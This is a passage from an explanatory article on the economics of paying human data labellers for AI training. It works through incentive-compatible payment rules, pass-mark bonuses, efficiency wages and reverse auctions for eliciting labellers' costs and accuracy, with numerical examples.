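$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} \times (1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error})$$

Here *α* is a small constant. This is the quadratic scoring rule with influence as the reward, so a labeller who believes 0.7 keeps the most weight, on average, by reporting 0.7. Hedge, a standard method in online learning, uses the same squared error but shrinks weights exponentially, and Hao and Duan's 2026 paper proves that it is not truthful. With a learning rate of 1, a labeller who is 70% sure would do best in a single round by reporting about 81%.

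They measure performance by regret, the developer's total squared error minus that of the best single labeller in hindsight. With equal weights, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds *T*. Under their rule with *N* labellers, it is at most:

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

Average regret per round therefore falls towards zero, but slowly. With five labellers and 100 weekly rounds, the bound is still about 0.27 per round, which is more than the squared error of 0.25 that a developer would get by ignoring the labellers and always putting the probability at 50%. The rule did better in simulations than this bound suggests, and the weights came to track accuracy, but the simulated beliefs and outcomes were random numbers.

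The model also assumes that the truth eventually becomes known. Their 2026 paper applies it to traffic reports, which road sensors can later confirm, and notes that ordinary crowdsourcing lacks this kind of check. For most preference labels, customers' reactions are at best a noisy substitute.

A more basic objection is to the payoff Hao and Duan assume, in which labellers value weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people who misreport care about how the final model behaves, rather than about their influence on an intermediate estimate. Such a labeller could report honestly for months to build up weight and then lie about the one topic that matters to them, which Hao and Duan's labellers would have no reason to do.

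Kleine Buening and colleagues assume instead that labellers want a model they like, and their results are much more pessimistic. They show that a single strategic labeller can make an existing training method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. They also show that with *k* labellers, any method that makes honesty optimal whatever the others do can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare. They propose a method that accepts a small incentive to lie. It takes the median of the labellers' estimated preferences, and under some further assumptions, labellers can gain less from lying as each of them compares more pairs.

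Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, remove the gain from exaggeration by counting which response each labeller prefers but not how strongly. They find that ordinary training on pooled preference labels approaches such a vote when labellers' choices contain no noise. With noise, labellers can again gain influence by exaggerating, since someone whose honest answers to a question would split 60–40 can pull the model further by choosing the same side every time. Ignoring intensity also means that a majority that barely cares can outvote a minority that cares a great deal. The possible loss of welfare has no upper limit in theory, but it was modest in four datasets of real preferences.

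None of these three models includes monetary pay for labellers. One contractor among Mercor's 30,000 has hardly any influence on an AI model and probably cares more about the pay. Slanted answers are a bigger risk when a few specialists label an entire topic, or when many labellers have similar leanings.

### How strong the guarantee is

Whether honesty is a labeller's best choice may depend on what other labellers do. The strongest guarantee is dominant-strategy IC, also called strategyproofness. It means that careful, honest work is at least as good for a labeller as any alternative, whatever the others do. Labellers need to know the payment rule and their own cost and accuracy, but they don't need to guess anything about other labellers. The $3.75 bonus meets this standard because it doesn't depend on anyone else's answers.

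Bayesian IC is weaker than dominant-strategy IC because honesty has to be best only on average, given what a labeller believes about the others' private information, and only if the others are honest too. The labeller needs roughly accurate beliefs about what the others are likely to have seen, and has to trust them to report it honestly. Every dominant-strategy rule is also Bayesian IC, whatever labellers believe, but the reverse does not hold. A Nash equilibrium similarly requires each labeller to do best given what the others do, but its basic form has no private information to average over.

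Designers accept the weaker guarantee because few rules meet the stronger one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey for that year's economics prize, explains that in quite general settings the only dominant-strategy rule is dictatorship, in which one person always gets their favourite outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues' 1/*k* result relies on the same theorem.

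*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) gives an image-labelling example of the weaker kind. Two labellers each pay a cost of 0.1 to look at an image. Each receives 5/32 if their labels agree and loses 5/32 if they differ. A labeller who has looked expects an honest partner to agree 82% of the time, so honesty earns 0.1 on average and lying loses 0.1. But if the partner always answers "cat", the best response is to answer "cat" without looking. (A later section takes up this problem of unwanted equilibria.)

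IC guarantees can also be weak, meaning other behaviour can do as well as honest work, or strict, meaning it always does worse. In the two-labeller example, looking and reporting honestly earns exactly what looking costs, for a net of zero. Picking a label at random without looking also nets zero, so the guarantee of effort is only weak. Flat pay is likewise only weakly IC for reporting, since a labeller who has already looked earns the same whether they lie or tell the truth.

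In the worked example, a bonus of $3.75 leaves the labeller indifferent between working carefully and guessing, and a bonus of $4 makes careful work better by $0.60 an hour. That small a margin may not affect labellers who don't keep track of their earnings, like many in Adamo and Cantarella's study.

### Why designers can study truthful rules only

A buyer could use countless rules, including auctions, haggling and menus of contracts, and labellers would lie under many of them. The revelation principle holds that for any equilibrium of any rule, there is a rule with the same outcome under which people report their private information and honesty is an equilibrium. The buyer can therefore limit the search to rules of this kind.

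Suppose labellers name their own hourly rate, and one who would accept as little as $12 does best by asking for $15. Asking for more would risk losing the work. The buyer could instead ask labellers for the lowest rate they would accept, then give them the terms they would have got by making their best request under the old rule. The labeller now reports $12 and gets the terms of a $15 request. Falsely reporting $14 would bring the terms of a different request, which the labeller could have made under the old rule but chose not to. Honest reporting is therefore optimal, but the buyer saves nothing because labellers get the same terms as before.

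A designer looking for the best rule can therefore search among truthful ones, using IC and IR as constraints. The Royal Swedish Academy stresses that such rules are not meant to describe real institutions. After finding the best truthful rule, the designer can translate it into a more familiar form, such as an auction. The principle also covers hidden effort. The labeller reports their cost or skill and receives a recommendation on how carefully to work, and the pay makes it optimal to report honestly and follow the recommendation.

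The principle does not guarantee that labellers will reach the honest equilibrium, since a truthful rule may have other equilibria. It also needs modification when several buyers compete for the same labellers. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that competing designers can reach outcomes that standard rules cannot support, by privately telling different people different things about how their rules work. Platforms that compete for the same labellers could do the same.

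## What it costs to meet both conditions when effort is hidden

A payment rule can satisfy individual rationality (IR) and incentive compatibility (IC) together, but the buyer may have to pay well above the labeller's floor to get both. To find the cheapest way, the buyer picks a level of effort *e* to aim for and a payment *w* for each possible result of the checks, so as to maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}[v(e) - w \mid e]$$

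Here *v*(*e*) is what labels made with that effort are worth. The buyer's choice has to respect three constraints, the last of which is limited liability (LL):

$$\text{IR:}\quad \mathbb{E}[u(w) \mid e] - c(e) \geq u_0$$

$$\text{IC:}\quad \mathbb{E}[u(w) \mid e] - c(e) \geq \mathbb{E}[u(w) \mid e'] - c(e') \quad \text{for every other effort } e'$$

$$\text{LL:}\quad w \geq 0$$

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets up nearly the same problem for a company that buys preference labels, but replaces the floor of zero on pay with general upper and lower bounds.

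The natural benchmark is the same problem without IC. If the buyer could see effort, they could offer the labeller in the worked example $12 an hour for careful work and nothing otherwise. The labeller would accept, work carefully and end up as well off as with the outside option. Economists call this outcome the first-best. *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (2023) describes the equivalent contract for someone hired to collect data, which pays exactly for the samples the buyer wants and leaves the collector no surplus.

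When effort is hidden, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) solves the buyer's problem in two steps. The first step finds, for each level of effort, the cheapest payments that make it the worker's best choice. The second picks the level that leaves the buyer the most profit. No payments can secure a kind of effort if a mix of behaviours that takes less effort would produce the same results. For example, if labellers who skim a document pass every check as often as those who read it, no payment scheme can get them to read it.

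### Where the rent comes from

In the worked example, let *κ* be the share of items the buyer checks, *p* = 0.9 the accuracy of careful work, *q* = 0.5 the accuracy of guessing and *c* = $0.15 the cost of care. IC requires a bonus of at least *c*/(*κ*(*p* − *q*)) for each right answer among the checked items. A careful labeller's expected pay per item is then:

$$\kappa \times \frac{c}{\kappa(p-q)} \times p = \frac{cp}{p-q} = \frac{0.15 \times 0.9}{0.4} = 0.3375$$

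The pay comes to $0.3375 an item, or $20.25 an hour, compared with a floor of $0.20 an item, or $12 an hour. The difference of $0.1375 an item, or $8.25 an hour, is rent.

The rent exists because guesses are sometimes right. A guesser collects $0.1875 an item in bonuses without effort, so a careful labeller must earn at least that much after subtracting the cost of effort. This is $0.1375 more than the outside option of $0.05. IC therefore determines the minimum payment, and IR holds without binding. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026), which studies payments based on a statistical test, likewise finds that only IC binds under limited liability, whereas both constraints bind without it.

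A buyer who could charge an entry fee of $8.25 an hour would get the rent back. Careful labellers and guessers would both pay the fee, so the incentive to be careful would not change, and expected pay would fall to $12. But a labeller with two or fewer right answers among the checked items would owe the buyer money, which limited liability rules out. A careful labeller would score that low in about one hour out of twelve.

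Rent can also lead the buyer to forgo careful work that is worth its cost. Flipping a coin gets 30 of 60 answers right for free, so careful labelling adds 24. Each extra right answer would cost 50 cents ($12/24) if effort were visible, but costs about 84 cents ($20.25/24) when effort is hidden. If an extra right answer is worth 70 cents to the buyer, careful labelling would create a surplus, but the buyer won't pay for it, and the labeller misses out on the rent.

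### Checking less often costs the same but adds risk

The share of items checked cancels out of the formula for expected pay. A buyer who checks fewer items has to raise the bonus in proportion, so the wage bill stays the same, but the labeller's income becomes much less predictable:

| Share of items checked | Bonus per right answer checked | Expected pay per hour | Standard deviation over an hour | Chance that a careful labeller earns nothing for ten items |
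|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0.375 | $20.25 | $0.87 | Almost none |
| 1 in 10 | $3.75 | $20.25 | $8.31 | 39% |
| 1 in 100 | $37.50 | $20.25 | $27.43 | 91% |

If labellers didn't mind risk, this arithmetic would favour checking almost nothing and offering an enormous prize, since checks cost money. But most people would want extra pay to accept the terms in the bottom row, so the buyer saves on checks but pays for the risk. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) notes that risk aversion and limited liability play similar roles in the theory, since both reflect that the buyer has more money than the worker and can bear losses more easily.

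### Pooling the checks

The buyer can get rid of most of the rent by judging many items together. Suppose a batch has 100 items, which cost $15 in effort to do carefully, and the buyer checks ten at random. Instead of paying for each right answer, the buyer pays one bonus if at least eight of the ten are right. A careful labeller passes 93% of the time and a guesser only 5.5% of the time. The bonus has to make that difference worth $15:

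$$\text{bonus} = \frac{15}{0.9298 - 0.0547} \approx \$17.14$$

The bonus alone gives a careful labeller $15.94 on average, which is below the floor of $20 for 100 items. The buyer adds a base of $4.06 to bring expected pay to $20. Separate bonuses for the same batch would have cost $33.75, so pooling removes all $13.75 of rent without charging anyone a fee.

Pooling works because a labeller who guesses can easily get one item right but is unlikely to get eight out of ten. Laux (2001), in *Limited-Liability and Incentive Contracting with Multiple Projects*, shows that putting several projects under one manager similarly relaxes the limited liability constraint, in effect because the reward for one project can depend on how the others turn out. Laux also warns that this gives firms a reason to overload managers with work. A labelling platform has a similar reason to make batches large, and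 a labeller who has to leave halfway through a large batch may be paid nothing for it.

Dütting and colleagues generalize the argument. When the worker has only two possible actions, the cheapest rule pays only for the result whose probability careful work raises by the largest factor. In the example, that result is ten out of ten, which is 357 times as likely with careful work as with guessing. But a careful labeller would miss the bonus 65% of the time, and the rule would not save the buyer anything, because expected pay cannot fall below $20.

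### Why a pass mark invites a little carelessness

The calculation above compared careful work on every item with guessing on every item. A labeller can also guess on just a few. Suppose they guess on one item out of 100. The buyer checks that item with a probability of 10%, and guessing lowers its chance of being right by 40 percentage points. Even then, the result matters only if exactly seven of the other nine checked items are right, which happens 17% of the time. The expected loss is therefore:

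$$0.1 \times 0.4 \times 0.172 \times 17.14 \approx \$0.12$$

Guessing on one item saves the labeller $0.15 in effort, so it is worth doing. Each further guess makes a narrow failure more likely, and a seventh would cost more than it saves, so the labeller does best by guessing on six items in 100. This gains them only about $0.11 but lowers their chance of passing from 93% to 88%.

The pass mark determines how serious the problem is. In each row below, the buyer sets the bonus so that a labeller does equally well by working carefully or by guessing on every item, and sets the base pay so that a careful labeller expects $20.

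| Right answers needed | Careful labeller passes | Guesser passes | Bonus | Base | Items worth guessing on, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 99% | 17% | $18.40 | $1.84 | 30 |
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 5% | $17.14 | $4.06 | 6 |
| 9 of 10 | 74% | 1% | $20.68 | $4.78 | None |
| 10 of 10 | 35% | 0.1% | $43.14 | $4.96 | None |

A lenient pass mark protects careful labellers from bad luck but also lets them pass with less effort. A mark strict enough to prevent this fails a quarter or more of the labellers who work carefully. The Chinese platforms in Yang's interviews that paid nothing until a batch met a preset standard used this kind of rule without base pay, so their labellers bore even more of the risk.

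Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, find that when someone handles several tasks, each extra unit of effort adds increasingly more to their payoff, then increasingly less. The 8 of 10 rule has the same effect. The first few careful items barely help a labeller who is guessing on the rest, items in the middle of the range help a great deal, and the last few again add little. Bond and Gomes describe the best incentive schemes in this setting as generally "fragile". The worked example is fragile too. If careful work is right 85% of the time instead of 90%, it raises expected pay by only $13.12, less than the $15 the effort costs, so the labeller does better to guess on all 100 items.

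### How quickly more checks close the gap

The two Liu papers, which share four authors, study how much a buyer gains from more checks when labellers can choose any level of care. Both measure the shortfall, which is the buyer's profit when effort is visible minus their best possible profit when it is hidden.

In the model by Liu, Wang and colleagues, a labeller considers some share *η* of the comparisons properly and picks at random on the rest. The buyer checks *n* comparisons, either against an expert's labels or by showing the labeller the same comparison twice (a later section explains how such checks work). Each check comes out well with probability:

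$$\frac{1 + k\eta}{2}$$

The constant *k* measures how much a check reveals about care. In the worked example, *k* is 0.8 because accuracy rises from 50% with no care to 90% with full care.

The theorems rest on several assumptions. Labellers dislike risk. Each extra unit of care costs the labeller at least as much as the one before, and each extra unit of quality is worth no more to the buyer than the one before. The results of the checks are independent, and their probabilities change smoothly with effort. The buyer's ideal level of care lies strictly between none and full. Pay can range widely enough to cover any effort plus the outside option, so limited liability doesn't create the rent described above. The buyer must also know the labeller's costs and attitude to risk well enough to predict how the labeller will respond.

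Under these assumptions, Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that:

- with a pass-or-fail bonus, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*)
- with linear pay, which rises steadily with the share of good checks, it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*
- no other payment rule, however complicated, can improve on the 1/*n* rate.

A buyer needs about 200 checks with linear pay, or about 320 with a pass-or-fail bonus, to halve the shortfall from its level at 100 checks.

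These results depend on labellers being risk-averse. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that if labellers cared only about average pay, linear pay would reach the benchmark with a single check. For the batch of 100 items, a labeller would earn $37.50 times the share of checked labels that are correct, minus $13.75. The $13.75 is the entry fee again, scaled up to the batch, so this solution also requires labellers who can owe money.

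For labellers who dislike risk, the shortfall is roughly proportional to the variance of pay, because the buyer has to compensate them for uncertainty. Under linear pay, the variance falls as 1/*n*, like that of any average. Under a pass-or-fail bonus, it would fall much faster if a labeller's effort stayed comfortably above the pass mark, because more checks would soon make failure extremely rare.

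But labellers respond to the extra checks. When they are nearly sure to pass, a little less care saves effort at almost no risk, so they move closer to the mark. The gain from slightly more care follows a bell-shaped curve around the mark, and with more checks the curve becomes taller and narrower. At a distance *x* above the mark, its height is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{n}\, e^{-anx^2}$$

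where *a* is a constant. The labeller stops where this height equals the cost of slightly more care, which is at a distance of about √(log *n*/*n*). The chance of failing there is roughly the height of the curve divided by *nx*, and this works out at 1/√(*n* log *n*).

The result is very different if labellers can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) prove in *Monitoring with Rich Data* that the shortfall under a pass-or-fail rule then shrinks exponentially, so each extra block of checks removes about the same fraction of what remains. No rule achieves a faster exponential rate, and the shortfall shrinks much more slowly under linear pay. Labellers in this model can't reduce their effort to just above the pass mark. They can only drop to a clearly lower level, which many checks will almost certainly detect. The buyer can therefore set a very lenient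 mark and rarely fail anyone who works as agreed. This fits a survey cited in the paper, in which firms most often reported giving bonuses to 75–100% of workers.

Whether fixed or continuous effort is the better model of labelling depends on how people choose their effort. A labeller who either reads the answers or clicks at random has two levels, but most can probably also read a little faster or skip the last paragraph. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue for continuous effort for this reason. They also point out that convergence is faster with fixed levels but towards a lower target, since the buyer's ideal level of care may not be among those available.

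The 1/√(*n* log *n*) rate also holds when checks aren't simply right or wrong, as with written answers that a reviewer might score on a continuous scale. In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues have the buyer estimate effort by maximum likelihood and pay a bonus if the estimate clears a threshold. They also construct a case in which no pass-or-fail rule that secures the ideal level of effort has a better rate.

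These theorems support linear pay, but they leave out rent. If pay has to start at zero and rise in proportion to the share of right answers, it costs $33.75 a batch however many items the buyer checks, because this is equivalent to the separate bonus. In the worked example, the buyer can avoid the extra cost by checking ten items and paying $4 for each right answer after the fourth. A careful labeller gets nine right on average and so expects $20, which just meets the floor. A guesser expects $4.95, slightly less than the $5 that a careful labeller keeps after effort. Guessing on only a few items also leaves the labeller worse off, because each guess saves $0.15 of effort but lowers expected pay by almost $0.16.

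The standard deviation of a careful labeller's pay is $3.79 under this rule, compared with $4.38 under the 8 of 10 rule. This rule gets more careful work for the same $20, with less risk to the labeller. But the margins are thin, so a real buyer would need to pay more to allow for labellers whose costs or accuracy differ from the example.

The evidence for the rates is mathematical. Liu, Wang and colleagues also ran simulations using comparison difficulties from real preference datasets, and linear pay closed the gap faster there too. But they assumed the labellers' costs and attitudes to risk rather than measuring them, and did not test the payment rules on paid labellers.

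### Good pay and the threat of removal

Buyers can avoid bonuses by paying a flat wage above the floor and removing labellers whose work fails the checks. Economists call this an efficiency wage. Removal punishes labellers only if the job is better than their alternative, so the threat depends on the rent they earn above the floor.

Suppose the buyer reviews each labeller once a week. A labeller who guesses for a week saves the cost of care but may lose all future work. Careful work is the better choice if:

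$$c \leq \frac{\delta d\,(w - c - u)}{1 - \delta}$$

Here *c* is the cost of care, *w* is the wage and *u* is the outside option, all in dollars per hour. *d* is the probability that the buyer catches and removes a labeller who guessed that week. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar next week, allowing for the chance that the project will have ended. The labeller's rent is *w* − *c* − *u*, and multiplying a weekly rent by *δ*/(1 − *δ*) gives the value today of receiving it every week from next week onwards. The formula assumes for now that the buyer never removes a careful labeller.

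Rearranging gives the lowest wage that works:

$$w = c + u + \frac{c(1-\delta)}{\delta d}$$

In the worked example, *c* is $9 and *u* is $3. If *δ* is 0.9, which fits a project expected to last about ten weeks, and the buyer catches half of those who guess, the wage is $14. This is cheaper than the $20.25 under separate bonuses because the prospect of the same future rent motivates the labeller every week. If the buyer catches only one guesser in ten, the wage rises to $22. If the buyer catches half but the project is expected to last only about two weeks, so that *δ* is 0.5, the wage is $30.

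Short and unpredictable projects therefore undermine this method. Katya's first project at Mercor stopped after two days, and a labeller who expects that has little future income to protect. The threat of removal also weakens when a removed labeller can quickly find similar work on another platform, since this raises *u*. If a rival's job leaves a labeller $5 an hour after subtracting the cost of effort, the $14 wage contains no rent, and the buyer would have to pay $16.

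Wrongful removal makes the method more expensive. Let *f* be the weekly probability that the buyer removes a careful labeller by mistake. The condition becomes:

$$c \leq \frac{\delta (d - f)(w - c - u)}{1 - \delta(1 - f)}$$

Mistakes weaken the incentive in two ways. Taking care raises a labeller's chance of keeping the job by only *d* − *f*, and the job is worth less to a careful labeller because they may lose it anyway.

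Suppose the buyer checks ten items a week and removes anyone with fewer than eight right. This catches 95% of guessers but also removes 7% of careful labellers. With *δ* at 0.9, the wage has to be $13.86, compared with $13.06 if the test never removed careful labellers. Raising the pass mark to nine catches 99% of guessers, but the wage has to rise to $16.65 because the test now removes 26% of careful labellers.

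With the pass mark at eight, more than half of careful labellers would fail at least one of ten weekly tests. A buyer could lower *f* by checking more items, waiting for two failures or reviewing appeals, though waiting also gives guessers more time.

Frick and colleagues note that economists often treat a flat wage with the threat of dismissal as another pass-or-fail contract, with continued employment as the prize. Labellers can therefore still gain by guessing on some items. If the wage is just high enough to deter them from guessing on all the items, a labeller facing the 8 of 10 test would again do best to guess on about six in every 100.

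Labellers' beliefs about removal matter as much as its true accuracy. If they think the buyer suspends accounts more or less at random, they see little difference between *d* and *f*, so careful work doesn't seem to protect them. If they see no difference, no wage is high enough to make careful work worthwhile.

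## Getting labellers to reveal their costs and skills

The payment rules so far assume that the buyer knows what careful work costs each labeller. Usually only the labeller knows this, and a buyer who guesses wrong either overpays or attracts nobody. *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing* (2014) proposes that workers submit bids stating their costs, and that a formula announced in advance determine whom the buyer hires and what each person earns. Because of the revelation principle, the designer can look for a formula that makes honest bids optimal.

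### A reverse auction for costs

In a reverse auction, the sellers bid and the lowest bids win. Suppose a buyer needs two labellers and three apply. The least they would accept per item, counting both effort and outside option, is $0.10, $0.14 and $0.20. Assume for now that all three are equally accurate and work carefully. The buyer hires the two lowest bidders and pays each the lowest losing bid, which is $0.20 if everyone bids honestly.

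| Labeller's cost | Result of an honest bid | Result of a lower bid | Result of a higher bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | Hired, gains $0.10 an item | No change | No change up to $0.20, then loses the work |
| $0.14 | Hired, gains $0.06 an item | No change | No change up to $0.20, then loses the work |
| $0.20 | Not hired, gains nothing | Below $0.14, hired at $0.14 and loses $0.06 an item | No change |

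A labeller's bid affects whether they get the work but not how much it pays. The other bids set a cut-off price, and a labeller who bids below it earns that price. A labeller who bids their true cost wins exactly when the price exceeds that cost, so no other bid can do better. This makes the auction incentive compatible (IC) in dominant strategies. It is also individually rational (IR), because winners never earn less than they bid and losers do no work.

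The buyer pays $0.40 for each pair of labels that the winners would have supplied for $0.24. Each winner labels 60 items an hour and so earns $12, compared with floors of $6 and $8.40. The difference is rent that they earn because only they know their costs.

Paying each winner their own bid gives labellers a reason to bid above their costs, since an honest bidder would gain nothing from the work. *An Efficient and Truthful Pricing Mechanism for Team Formation in Crowdsourcing Markets* (2018) uses two rules of this kind as baselines and notes that neither prevents workers from overbidding. Suppose each of the three labellers thinks the others' costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0.05 and $0.25. In equilibrium they bid about $0.19, $0.20 and $0.23, and the buyer pays $0.39 a pair, almost the same as before. Averaged over all the costs the labellers might have, the buyer pays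 exactly the same as under the earlier rule. But under pay-your-bid, labellers have to guess their rivals' bids, and a low-cost labeller who guesses badly can lose the work to a more expensive one.

When the budget is fixed, the higher payments needed for a truthful auction can reduce how many labellers a buyer can hire. With $0.30 a pair, a buyer who knew the costs could hire the two cheaper labellers. The truthful auction would need $0.40 to hire both, so a buyer using it could afford only one, at $0.14. For large crowds, *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing* gives a truthful rule that stays within budget and secures at least 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, of what a buyer who knew every cost could get. It also proves that no such rule can guarantee more.

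### An auction for labellers who know their error rates

When labellers differ in accuracy, the lowest bidder may not be the best value. Garg and colleagues design an auction in which labellers report their error rates. Labeller *i* gets each label wrong with probability *η*ᵢ, which is below one in three. The cost per label, *c*(*η*), falls as the error rate rises, and the buyer knows this function.

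The buyer will choose among *N* candidate classifiers, which are rules for sorting items into two classes, by picking the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. One of the candidates is perfect. The buyer wants a probability of at least 1 − *δ* that the chosen classifier is wrong on no more than a share *ε* of new items. Buying *m*ᵢ labels from each labeller is enough if:

$$\sum_i m_i\,\psi(\eta_i) \geq \log\frac{N}{\delta}, \qquad \psi(\eta) = -\log\left[1 - \varepsilon\left(1 - e^{-(1-3\eta)/8}\right)\right]$$

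Here *ψ*(*η*) measures how much one label contributes. With a million candidates, *ε* at 10% and *δ* at 5%, the buyer needs about 2,000 labels from a labeller with a 10% error rate, or about 3,440 from one with a 20% error rate.

The buyer chooses how many labels to take from each person, and a payment *p*ᵢ, so as to minimise the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i\right]$$

The choice must satisfy the learning guarantee, Bayesian IC and IR. Garg and colleagues solve this with a method that the economist Roger Myerson developed for auctions, which replaces each labeller's cost with a higher "virtual cost":

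$$v(\eta) = c(\eta) + \frac{1 - \Phi(\eta)}{\phi(\eta)}\,|c'(\eta)|$$

*Φ*(*η*) is the probability that a labeller's error rate is at most *η*, and *φ* is the corresponding density. The added term reflects the rent that goes to less accurate labellers. They have lower costs and could pose as this one, so a buyer willing to buy at this labeller's price has to leave them more profit. The buyer buys every label from the labeller with the lowest virtual cost per unit of learning, *v*/*ψ*.

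Let *m*(*η*) be the number of labels the buyer takes from a winner who reports *η*, and let *q* be the lowest error rate that person could have reported and still won. Rearranged slightly, the winner's payment is:

$$p = m(q)\,c(q) + \int_q^{\eta} c(t)\,m'(t)\,dt$$

The winner earns *c*(*q*) for each of the first *m*(*q*) labels. Each further label earns them a little less than the one before, and the last earns exactly their true cost. A winner who exaggerated their error rate would get a larger contract, but would be paid less for the extra labels than they cost to produce.

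Garg and colleagues then simplify the payment to *c*(*q*) for every label, but this version is not truthful, because the winner can earn more by overstating their error rate. Suppose the winner has a 20% error rate, has costs of $0.10 a label and is paid a flat $0.15 a label. If they report their error rate honestly, they get a contract for 3,439 labels and make a profit of $172. Claiming an error rate of 25% raises the contract to 5,456 labels and the profit to $273.

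Even with the correct payment, the auction suits few buyers. IC requires that the contract never shrinks as the reported error rate rises. If accurate labellers got larger contracts, the pay needed to attract them would appeal even more to cheaper, less accurate labellers, who would claim to be accurate. The auction therefore works only if less accurate labellers are better value across the whole range of error rates. But a label from someone who is wrong almost a third of the time contributes almost nothing, so it would have to cost almost nothing, and nobody with a decent outside option would work for that. A buyer could use a test to exclude the least accurate applicants, but the auction would still not suit buyers who get better value from experts.

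### Why skill is harder to elicit than cost

The value of a labeller's work depends on other labellers' skills, but not on their costs. Economists call this interdependent values. Suppose a buyer who already has a label from one person considers paying a second person who is right 70% of the time. If the first is right 60% of the time, following the second instead raises accuracy by ten percentage points. If the first is right 90% of the time, the buyer would follow the first whenever they disagreed, so the second label would be worthless.

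*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1999) proves that truthful rules in such settings cannot in general be efficient, that is, always choose the option with the highest total value. One of its theorems covers people who have private information both about their own payoff and about something that matters only to others, such as a labeller whose cost and skill are both private.

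Suppose two labellers both need $0.15 an item, but one is 90% accurate and the other 60%. If pay can't depend on how the labels turn out, each could submit the other's report and gain as much as the other would. A truthful rule must therefore leave them equally well off at this or any other cost they share. When a labeller's cost falls by a cent, their expected gain rises by a cent times their probability of being hired, so two labellers who are equally well off at every cost must have the same probability of being hired. An efficient rule would hire the accurate one more often, so it can't be truthful.

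The theorem holds however much the buyer spends, but it assumes that each person's private information is statistically independent of everyone else's. Jehiel and Moldovanu also show that efficiency is possible when a single number captures what each person knows, provided that the options a higher number makes more attractive to that person are also the ones it makes more valuable overall. The auction for error rates requires a similar match, so it works only when the cheaper, less accurate labellers are the better value.

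### Paying after the truth is known

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed another way to avoid the impossibility: an efficient rule exists if people see how the decision turned out for them before the final payments. Bhat, Nath and colleagues (2014), in *A Mechanism to Optimally Balance Cost and Quality of Labeling Tasks*, apply this idea to labelling in their QUEST mechanism.

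The buyer needs a yes-or-no label for one item, such as whether a patient needs an operation. Labellers' costs are public, their accuracies are private and their errors are independent. Labellers report their accuracies, and the buyer hires the group with the highest expected reward minus costs. The buyer then acts on the labels, learns the truth and pays each hired labeller:

$$\text{pay}_i = c_i + \alpha\,(W - W_{-i})$$

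*W* is the buyer's actual reward minus the costs of everyone hired. *W*₋ᵢ is an estimate of what *W* would have been without labeller *i*, and *α* is the share of the difference that the labeller receives.

Suppose the right decision is worth $1 to the buyer, a wrong one is worth nothing, and yes and no are equally likely. A labeller with a cost of $0.15 and 90% accuracy raises the buyer's expected reward from $0.50 to $0.90, a net gain of $0.25 after the labeller's cost. If *α* is one half, this labeller expects to be paid $0.275. A labeller with the same cost but only 60% accuracy would cause a net loss of $0.05, so the buyer would not hire them if they reported their accuracy honestly. They could get the job by claiming 90% accuracy, but would expect to be paid only $0.125 for work that costs them $0.15.

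Bhat and colleagues prove that QUEST:

- chooses the efficient group of labellers
- makes honesty each labeller's best choice whatever the others' accuracies are, provided that the others are honest
- gives every labeller an expected payment that at least covers their cost
- needs no money from outside, whereas Mezzetti's rule can run a deficit.

The buyer also expects to gain if *α* is small enough and hiring labellers creates value overall. If even the best choice is expected to lose money, no efficient and truthful rule can satisfy both sides without a subsidy.

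Bhat and colleagues call their IR guarantee "ex post", but it holds only on average over the labels and the truth. In the example, the labeller is wrong 5% of the time when the buyer's own guess would have been right, and then owes the buyer $0.425. Limited liability would rule this out. QUEST also requires the truth to be known before labellers are paid. This is plausible for a patient but, as Bhat and colleagues point out, not for a large set of documents labelled to train a classifier. They leave the case where both costs and skills are private to future work.

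### Testing claims about quality

Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, study that case for a buyer who uses data to estimate a quantity. The buyer scores each seller by price per label multiplied by noise, the variance that one label contributes to the estimate. The seller with the lowest score wins, and the second-lowest score sets the price.

Suppose one seller charges $0.20 a label with a noise of 1, and another charges $0.12 with a noise of 2. Their scores, price times noise, are 0.20 and 0.24. The lower score wins, so the seller with the higher price gets the work and earns $0.24 a label. If the buyer already knows each seller's noise, perhaps from test tasks, pricing honestly is a dominant strategy for each seller. If sellers report their own noise, the cheaper seller can claim a noise of 1.2, win with a score of 0.144 and earn about $0.17 a label.

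Hu and colleagues therefore have the buyer estimate the noise from the delivered data and pay nothing if it is higher than the seller claimed. Because even an honest seller could fail this test by bad luck, a seller does nearly as well as possible by slightly overstating the noise and adding a small margin to the price. Both distortions shrink as the buyer purchases more data. The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because pay depends on the delivered data, and honesty and efficiency are only approximate.

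In one simulation, a buyer wanted to know how often an image classifier agrees with people. Sellers claimed to supply a certain number of independent labels per image, but could have reused labels or hired people who make the same mistakes. With no test, sellers did best by exaggerating as much as possible. A strict test made them understate their quality considerably, while a lenient one brought their claims close to the truth. But the model treats quality as fixed, so it doesn't cover labellers who could do better work but choose not to. A seller who fails the test also loses payment for the whole delivery, which a company can absorb more easily than an individual labeller.

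### Posted prices that adapt

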